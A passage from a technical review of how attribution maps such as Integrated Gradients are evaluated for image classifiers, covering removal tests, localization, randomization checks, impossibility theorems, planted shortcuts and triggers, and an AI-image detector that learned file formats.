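### Filling holes from their surroundings

ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), tries to prevent this leak. It fills each hole with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's edge harder to see. The test needs no retraining.

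ROAD probably reverses the advantage of scattered maps because it estimates missing pixels from their neighbours. If a missing pixel lies between neighbours with values of 0.50 and 0.52, an estimate of 0.51 restores nearly all of its information. In the middle of a large hole, the neighbours are missing too. A map that scatters its highest scores may therefore do well with a grey filler and poorly under ROAD, even on the same classifier.

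The results for SAMP, whose maps contain isolated spikes, show how much the choice of test can matter. The table compares SAMP with IG on ImageNet, using results from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*. Each ROAD figure is the curve for removing the lowest-scored pixels first minus the curve for removing the highest-scored first, so higher is better in every column.

| Network | Insertion − deletion: IG | Insertion − deletion: SAMP | ROAD: IG | ROAD: SAMP |
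|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.159 | 0.288 | 0.151 | 0.120 |
| VGG-16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.207 | 0.105 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.192 | 0.309 | 0.213 | 0.187 |

SAMP beats IG on all three networks in one test and loses on all three in the other. The spikes explain only part of this. SAMP still beats IG when ROAD removes the highest-scored pixels first, with 0.050 against 0.069 on ResNet-18 (lower is better). It loses when ROAD removes the lowest-scored pixels first, with 0.170 against 0.220 (higher is better).

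Removing the lowest-scored pixels first is much like running insertion backwards, because both tests show how well the classifier does with only the highest-scored pixels intact. SAMP did better on the insertion test on the same network, 0.328 to 0.256, so the filler that replaces the missing pixels is a likely reason for the reversal. SAMP's search starts insertions from a blurred image, so a test with a blurred filler would suit it, but *Spectral Integrated Gradients* doesn't name the filler used in its insertion and deletion tests.

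### Pointing at the object

Localization tests compare a map with a hand-drawn object mask or box. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside. Top-K intersection does the same for the K highest-scored pixels, with K = 1,000 in Kavak and Wachinger's tests. If the mask contains n pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fall inside it. Another common measure, intersection over union, thresholds the map and divides the area it shares with the mask by the total area the two cover.

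These tests don't require removing or replacing pixels, but they assume that the classifier relies on the object. They are also easier to pass when the object is large. If the object fills 60 percent of the image, a randomly chosen pixel will fall on it, and so pass the pointing game, 60 percent of the time.

Kavak and Wachinger included control methods to show what localization scores don't measure. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network and discards its negative part at every ReLU. Guided Backprop does the same but also blocks the signal at units that were inactive on the forward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. The table averages their ResNet-50 results over ImageNet and pets for the pointing game, and over all three datasets for the other scores. Lower is better for similarity between classes.

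| Map | Pointing game | Similarity between classes | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.785 | 0.9999 | −0.003 | 0.205 | −0.041 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.837 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.150 | −0.016 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.909 | 0.860 | −0.002 | 0.168 | −0.003 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.769 | 0.569 | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.000 |
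| IG, 16 noise baselines | 0.883 | 0.430 | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.188 |

A map can evidently highlight the object without explaining the prediction. Deconvolution gives practically the same map for any class, yet in the pointing game its top pixel falls on the object 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than IG's. Guided Grad-CAM scores highest in this test, and its maps also change little with the class.

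The faithfulness estimate also fails to show that Deconvolution is unreliable. On the pet photographs, Deconvolution scored 0.402 and IG 0.110. On faithfulness correlation, all three controls scored about zero, but IG scored barely higher, at 0.025. On insertion minus deletion, IG scored level with Guided Grad-CAM. The removal tests therefore give little reason to trust IG with a black baseline on this network.

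### Switching the class

Similarity between classes catches a failure that the other tests can miss. It compares two maps of the same photograph with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical maps.

A low similarity doesn't show that either map is right, since two maps of independent noise would also be dissimilar. Correct maps can also have a similarity above zero. If the classes are two breeds of dog, for example, fur may be evidence for both.

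The use of logits adds another complication. Suppose a network adds the same function h(x) to the logit of every class. The softmax cancels h, so the predictions don't change, but linearity adds the IG map of h to the map for every class:

$$\mathrm{IG}(F_c+h)=\mathrm{IG}(F_c)+\mathrm{IG}(h).$$

If the shared part h is large, all the maps look alike even though IG has attributed each logit correctly. Kavak and Wachinger explain logits, so some of the similarity they measure could come from a shared part like this. Explaining the difference between two logits would cancel the shared part.

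### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, change the network instead of the class. They replace its trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and recompute the map as they go. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the check with FORGrad's filter, which didn't change whether any method passed or failed.

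One weakness of the check is that the factor x − x′ in IG can preserve the photograph's outlines even if the gradients are random, so some of the similarity may come from the photograph.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, uninformative maps with no correlation between pixels pass these checks easily, because one noise map doesn't resemble another. Second, when only the upper layers are randomized, strongly active channels below them tend to keep a strong influence on the output, so even an accurate map should change only partly.

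The check is therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for ranking them. A map that stays the same after complete randomization fails a basic requirement, but a larger change doesn't indicate a better map.

### Three papers and three rankings

Three papers from 2026 report scores for IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, so we can check how well the scores from one paper hold in another. The ResNet-18 results below come from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, the averages over three datasets and two networks come from Kavak and Wachinger, and the ResNet-101 results come from Myana and colleagues.

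| Setting | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | IG | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| | Guided IG | 0.314 | 0.064 | 0.251 |
| | Blur IG | 0.350 | 0.038 | 0.312 |
| Average of six settings | IG | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.013 |
| | Guided IG | 0.261 | 0.227 | 0.035 |
| | Blur IG | 0.302 | 0.203 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.007 |
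| | Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | −0.195 |
| | Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.430 | −0.120 |

In Kavak and Wachinger's averages, Guided IG is better than IG on deletion but worse on insertion, while Blur IG is better on both. The ranking depends on the model. On ResNet-18, both methods clearly beat IG, but on ResNet-101, IG beats them on both tests.

Some of this is due to the network. Myana and colleagues also tested EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, where the insertion ranking reversed and both alternatives beat IG. On MobileNetV4, Guided IG scored 0.356 and IG scored 0.169.

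It doesn't explain the deletion results for Guided IG. Myana and colleagues found Guided IG worse than IG on all six ImageNet networks they tabulate, but it was better on all three ImageNet networks in *Spectral Integrated Gradients* and in all six of Kavak and Wachinger's settings. The levels differ too, with IG's deletion score four times as high on ResNet-101 as on ResNet-18. Differences this consistent suggest that the papers used different deletion tests or different versions of Guided IG.

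The other two papers use different versions of Guided IG and Blur IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* moves 10 percent of the pixels at each step of Guided IG. Kavak and Wachinger move 25 percent and limit how far the path can stray from the straight line, which should bring the map closer to IG's. They also start Blur IG from a wider blur, with a standard deviation of 50 rather than 35, and take half as many steps.

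Only Kavak and Wachinger name the filler where they define insertion and deletion, so readers can't trace its effect across all three. The baseline can reverse the order of these methods. When *Spectral Integrated Gradients* gave IG and Guided IG the same baseline on ResNet-18, Guided IG scored higher with the average colour (0.332 to 0.272), but IG scored higher with a blurred photograph (0.304 to 0.288).

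The papers also differ in which output they explain. Kavak and Wachinger compute maps for the logit but score them with the probability, while *Spectral Integrated Gradients* uses the probability for both. Computing its maps for the logit instead lowered its insertion minus deletion score in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. That is almost as large as the 0.153 gap between IG and Blur IG on ResNet-18. The paper reports that the order of the methods stayed the same, so the choice of output probably explains differences in score level more than the reversals in order.

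The scores also depend on how the three colour channels are combined. Kavak and Wachinger add the channel scores with their signs before ranking the pixels. In their results for the plain gradient, taking absolute values first raises the average insertion score from 0.244 to 0.346 but worsens the deletion score from 0.254 to 0.280. The change in insertion is larger than any gap between IG, Guided IG and Blur IG in the same benchmark.

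Localization scores don't rank the methods consistently either. On ResNet-18, Guided IG beat IG in the pointing game, 0.606 to 0.558, but overlapped less with the marked boxes, 0.459 to 0.494. The two measures can disagree because the pointing game considers only where the highest score falls, while overlap also depends on where the rest of the credit goes.

Any claim that one of these methods is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the network, filler, baseline, explained output and treatment of channels. Blur IG has the strongest evidence of an advantage over IG with a black baseline, since it scores better on both removal tests in two of the three papers. However, the ResNet-101 results show that this advantage may not hold for a new network.

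### Removing parts without leaving holes

FunnyBirds, a benchmark by Hesse and colleagues (2023), avoids the problem of holes by using computer-drawn birds assembled from separate parts. The software can draw a bird without its beak instead of painting over the beak with grey. Myana and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test path methods on three networks.

One of its tests, single deletion, removes each part in turn and compares the resulting drops in the class score with the total credit on each part. A result of 0.5 means no rank correlation. On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.59, and Guided IG and Blur IG both scored 0.44. On a vision transformer, all three scored between 0.65 and 0.67.

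The target sensitivity test switches the class and also checks whether credit moves to the right place. For each bird, it picks two other classes that share different parts with it. The map for each class should give more credit to the parts the bird shares with that class. A random map would score about 0.5.

| Network | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
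| VGG-16 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Blur IG is close to chance, although its maps differed more between classes than IG's did in Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, with a similarity of 0.530 against 0.612. The datasets and networks differ, and the results are also compatible, since a map can change a great deal between classes without moving credit to the relevant parts. The FunnyBirds test is more informative about where the credit goes, but its simple drawn birds lack the textures and cluttered backgrounds of photographs, so a method's results may not carry over.

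### Measuring noise in the map

Myana and colleagues also propose to measure the noise in a map directly. One of their two measures passes a 3 × 3 filter over the map,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives zero where the scores are constant or change steadily. From the results it estimates a noise variance σ², and the final score is −log₁₀ σ², so higher means less noise. It needs only one map per photograph, whereas their stability tests need maps for 50 altered copies.

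Like two of the stability measures, the formula favours methods with small scores, such as ERIG. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the variance by a million and raises the result by 6 without changing the pattern. ERIG's lead over the next-best method on ImageNet was 6.7 to 10.5. Scaling the maps to the same total absolute credit before measuring them would make the comparison fairer.

Even then, the measure has no connection to the classifier's behaviour, and a completely uniform map would get an infinitely good score. Myana and colleagues say it should accompany tests of fidelity and localization. They also show that other measures of tidiness disagree. On five of six networks, IDGI ranked first on a measure of how unequally the scores are distributed, while ERIG scored better on measures based on entropy and image compression.

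### Which tests to combine

A removal test and a class switch are the most useful combination because each detects failures that the other misses. A noise map can pass a class switch but should do poorly on insertion, while Deconvolution can find the object but fails the class switch. Faithfulness correlation with sets of equal size is a good addition because it checks the size of the scores as well as their order. Localization is better treated as a secondary result unless other evidence shows that the classifier relies on the object.

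The removal test should report insertion and deletion separately and use at least two fillers. One can leave visible holes, and the other can estimate the missing pixels from their surroundings, as ROAD does. If a method scores best with both fillers, its lead is unlikely to come from the arrangement of its highest scores or from a match between filler and baseline.

Differences between methods also need a suitable statistical test. Myana and colleagues found that the fidelity scores of different methods overlap substantially across photographs. Kavak and Wachinger compare two methods photograph by photograph, which removes much of the variation between photographs, and they correct for the number of tests. This is better than reporting only averages, but it can't correct a bias that affects every photograph in the same way.

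Their benchmark still lacks a random map, so it doesn't show how much of a deletion score comes from simply making holes in the image. Uniform noise would be a poor control for methods that produce smooth maps, given how differently Muzellec and colleagues' scattered and clustered maps scored. A closer control would be the same method's map of a different photograph, which has the same kind of speckle or smoothness but no information about the image under test. The method's map of the test image should at least score much better than this control.

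## Can a map show what the classifier relies on?

People usually consult an attribution map to answer a practical question, such as whether the classifier uses the watermark on a set of X-rays, whether a small change to a patch would alter the prediction, or whether a doctor should trust a diagnosis. A good insertion or deletion score doesn't answer any of these questions. The map can omit what the classifier used, or it can highlight the right place and the viewer may still infer the wrong reason.

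### One score, many behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a complete and linear method, such as IG, can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a classifier responds to small changes in its input. One such question is whether the class score rises, falls or stays the same when one pixel is brightened slightly.

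Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the baseline is black, and we want to know how the class score changes between 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows four possible class scores that depend only on this pixel and change linearly between the listed points.

| Class score | At 0 (black) | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Rises |
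| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Falls |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | None |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | Rises |

With a single pixel, completeness fixes the attribution at F(0.8) − F(0). A, B and C therefore get the same attribution, although each responds differently to brightening. D behaves exactly like A near the photograph but gets an attribution of 0. By changing the value at black, F(0), we can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the photograph.

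The same functions work in a full-size image. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on any other pixel, this pixel scores the same as in the table and the rest score zero.

Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding, from the map alone, whether the pixel has a local effect. A and C have identical maps, so the rule answers "yes" with the same probability h for both. It is right about A with probability h and right about C with probability 1 − h. Bilodeau and colleagues call the worst-case probability of detecting a real effect the sensitivity, and the worst-case probability of correctly reporting no effect the specificity. Because of pairs like A and C,

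$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 ,$$

and a coin flip already reaches 1.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value, also qualifies.
- The pixel can move in both directions, and the baseline has values outside the range we are asking about.
- The possible classifiers include functions that behave as we like near the photograph and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

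A black pixel doesn't meet the second condition when the baseline is also black, but IG then gives it a score of zero whatever the classifier does, so the map is no more helpful there. Scoring regions instead of single pixels doesn't avoid the problem, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of pixels.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from a map. It doesn't show that the axioms contradict each other, and IG satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. In the first three rows of the table, IG's score of 0.5 is also the correct value for a different quantity, the amount the class score would fall if the pixel turned black.

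### Does changing the path or baseline help?

The counterexample also applies to Guided IG and other methods with adaptive paths, even though they violate the linearity that the theorem assumes. Each class score in the table depends on one pixel, so any path from black to 0.8 gives that pixel an attribution of F(0.8) − F(0).

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness and the dummy property together determine the attributions of any model that uses only one input, even without linearity. IDGI violates linearity but has both of these properties, so it can't distinguish A, B and C either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity in their own framework.

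A baseline chosen to suit the classifier is a more serious exception. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that tailoring the comparison data to each model typically breaks linearity. IG² and FRInGe also use the classifier to find their baselines, so two classifiers can have different baselines for the same photograph. The proof above compares classifiers that share a baseline, so it doesn't cover these methods, but their maps might still not show what the classifier relies on.

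Moving the baseline close to the photograph makes the scores better reflect the effect of small changes. From a baseline of 0.7, A scores 0.1, B scores −0.1 and C scores 0, which matches their behaviour between 0.7 and 0.8. But these scores no longer account for the rise in the class score from its value for a black image.

### Are trained networks better behaved?

The theorem allows any classifier in a very large class, but training may rarely produce one like the functions in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two responses to this objection, but neither is conclusive for images.

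The first result is an average over simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. However, the proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, and the stated result omits this condition. A single baseline of 0.9 with n = 2 meets the stated conditions, but the signs then disagree only about 1 percent of the time.

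The second is an experiment with convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. It used ten networks, 20 test images and ten sampled pixels for each dataset. Each pixel was varied by up to 10 percent of its range in both directions. The attributions were then tested as predictors of two things: whether brightening the pixel raised the output more than darkening it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

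On both questions, IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. On tabular data such as credit applications, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better.

The gradient isn't complete, so its failure on images suggests that something besides the theorem was at work. One possible cause is that a single pixel usually has a tiny effect. When the researchers tried smaller changes, rounding sometimes hid the effect entirely. The experiment is good evidence against using one pixel's score to predict the effect of changing that pixel, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a bright region can reveal that a classifier uses a watermark.

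In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask how simple a model must be before an explanation tells us anything. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then discard those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the original set did. This is a weak test, because an explanation can pass by ruling out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood.

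Gradients still fail this test for differentiable functions in general. For any finite sample of inputs, we can bend the function in a small area around the explained input to produce any gradient there, without changing the function's value at any sampled point. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't prevent this, but gradients become informative if we also limit how fast they can change.

These theorems cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. But they extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, which probably matters for IG as software computes it, since a 50-step map comes from 50 gradients. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation. For image classifiers, this would mean reporting how quickly the gradients change. Speckled maps already suggest that they can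 change very quickly.

Their result also qualifies a claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient always detects a local effect if the neighbourhood is small enough. In the proof, how small it must be depends on the model. A user who doesn't know the required size can still be misled by a class score that is flat at the photograph and starts rising just beyond it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated and many different models fit the data, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this is a reason for caution when comparing rankings between retrained networks.

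### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the classifier on inputs that answer it. Suppose the class score can change by at most L per unit of brightness, and we want to know whether it moves by at least ε when one pixel varies over a range of width δ. If the largest change occurs well inside the range, the effect is also visible for a distance of ε/L on either side. A random test value therefore detects it with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ), and n tests detect it with a probability of at least

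$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests are enough for a probability of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. Ten pixels need an estimated 20,000 runs for a probability above 90 percent, and an effect that peaks at the edge of the range could need far more.

The task is much easier for a watermark, because nobody needs to vary its pixels independently. A developer can run the classifier on each photograph with and without the watermark and compare the outputs. IG adds little to this comparison, because if the baseline is the same photograph without the watermark, completeness makes the pixel scores sum to exactly the difference between the two outputs.

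The developer has to suspect the watermark before testing for it, and nobody can list every possible artefact in advance. Attribution maps therefore have a narrower use, which is to suggest what to test. Researchers have studied how well the maps do this by planting cues themselves.

### Cues planted in bird photographs

A planted cue is a reliable test only if the network must use it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and trained models so that the relative importance of features would be known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that some of the models could have ignored the planted object, because the background alone was enough to predict the label.

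Zhou and colleagues built a dataset in which only a known alteration to the image predicts the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, shuffled the labels at random, and then altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that classifies these photographs with more than 95 percent accuracy must therefore rely on the alteration.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe of shifted colours, a dimmed centre or a blurred border. About 70 percent of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these, they measured the share of absolute credit that fell inside the whole area where the alteration could appear. They used the whole area because a network can also recognize the negative class by the empty space where a watermark would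 have been.

GradientSHAP, which resembles Expected Gradients, was the only path method tested. It did best of the five methods, placing 69 percent of the credit in areas that covered 40 percent of the image on average. A random map would place about 40 percent there. Maps were often better for detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence, and GradientSHAP did better with more visible watermarks, although people most need help with faint ones.

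Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100 percent, which may be too strict. Suppose the class score is 10w + h, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without one, and h depends on the bird and is between −2 and 2. The watermark determines every prediction, but the bird still affects the class score, so it should get some credit. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the missing 31 percent is error in the map.

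Their practical advice doesn't depend on that figure. Before using a method to look for unknown shortcuts, developers should train a network that must use a known shortcut and check whether the method finds it.

### Image triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted bugs in ImageNet classifiers by adding patches to a small number of images and changing their labels during two rounds of extra training. Afterwards, a smiley emoji made the network classify almost any photograph as a bullfrog, and a green star made it classify wallets as orangutans. The four patch triggers caused the intended misclassification 92 to 98 percent of the time.

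They then ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, including IG and GradientSHAP, on 100 images containing triggers. For both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, they correlated each map with a mask of the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, consistently beat an edge detector. On average, the plain gradient and four methods that alter the input did modestly better than the edge detector, but IG and GradientSHAP did not.

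IG does poorly on this test, but the correlation can also penalize correct maps. A 64 × 64 patch covers about 8 percent of a 224 × 224 image. If the network responds to only one quarter of the patch, a map that highlights exactly that quarter has a correlation of just 0.48 with the full mask. The green star also works only on wallets, so its effect depends on both the star and the wallet. IG should then give some credit to the wallet, but this counts as an error because the wallet lies outside the mask.

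Casper and colleagues emphasize that an attribution map can highlight only features that are present in the image, a limit that better maps would not remove. They supplied images that contained the triggers, such as an emoji, but a developer looking for an unknown bug may have no images that trigger it.

Neither Casper and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested Guided IG, Blur IG or IG averaged over noise baselines. These newer methods might find more of the planted cues than the older ones they tested.

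### Detecting AI-made images

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-made photographs in online shop reviews and asked whether a heatmap could support its verdicts, even though the evidence it uses is hard to see. The detector uses a vision transformer, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

The maps were tested on 200 photographs with AI-made edits and 60 entirely AI-made images. The deletion columns show how much more the detector's score fell after blurring the map's top regions than after blurring random ones. Average precision measures how well the map ranks edited pixels above the rest, with 1 being perfect.

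| Map | Deletion, edited | Deletion, fully AI-made | Average precision on the edit | Top pixel on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| IG | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 0.605 |

IG clearly beat the random map on deletion, so it found regions that affect the detector. But it ranked the edited pixels barely better than the random map did, and far worse than a blob in the centre of the image. A moderator who took IG's brightest area to be the forged part would usually be wrong.

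IG may still have represented the detector accurately. The detector recognized only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as AI-made, so in many of the others the edit may have had little effect on its score. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the areas users had asked them to change.

The deletion results also depend on the version of the detector and on how regions are deleted. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on that version. For the deletion results, Kuturin and colleagues used only blur to delete regions. When they used the average colour instead on the earlier detector, the advantage of one family of maps reversed.

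### A location isn't a reason

The worst shortcut Kuturin and colleagues found was the file format, which has no particular location in an image. Their real photographs were stored as WebP and the AI-made ones as JPEG. One detector separated them almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999. When they converted the AI-made test images to WebP, the area fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognize the format.

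They then converted the AI-made training images and retrained the detector. It scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7 percent of AI-made images in their original format, because it had learned traces of the conversion instead. Giving both classes the same final conversion worked much better, though the detector still depended somewhat on file history.

Both discoveries came from changing the files and running the detector again. A heatmap can only distribute scores over the pixels that carry traces of JPEG compression, without identifying compression as the cause. If those pixels show a torn shoe, a viewer may decide that the shoe looks fake.

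The same mistake is easy to make with medical images. A shortcut is easy to recognize if the map highlights a hospital's printed label, but harder to spot if the cue lies inside the area a doctor would examine anyway. For example, if a tube used to treat a lung condition crosses the diseased part of the lung, a map that highlights this area could mean that the classifier recognizes the disease or the tube.

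Comparing maps with expert markings can't show which of these explanations is right, because the map would match the marking in both cases. A mismatch is also ambiguous. In Geiger and colleagues' chest X-rays, most of IG's credit fell outside the marked areas. The classifier may have used those other areas, or the map may have misplaced the credit. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that agreement with human judgment shows only that an explanation is plausible.

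Even when a map correctly shows what the classifier relies on, that feature may not be a medical reason for the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey warn that an attribution isn't a causal effect unless further assumptions hold. Erasing the tube from the image may lower the predicted probability of disease, even though the tube doesn't cause the disease.

A developer can find out which feature in a highlighted area the classifier relies on by changing one feature at a time. For the lung, the developer could erase only the tube, then go back to the original image and replace only the diseased tissue. If only the first change lowers the score, the classifier was relying on the tube, even though the map highlighted the correct location. Cues such as file format, overall brightness and image sharpness need separate tests, whatever the map highlights.
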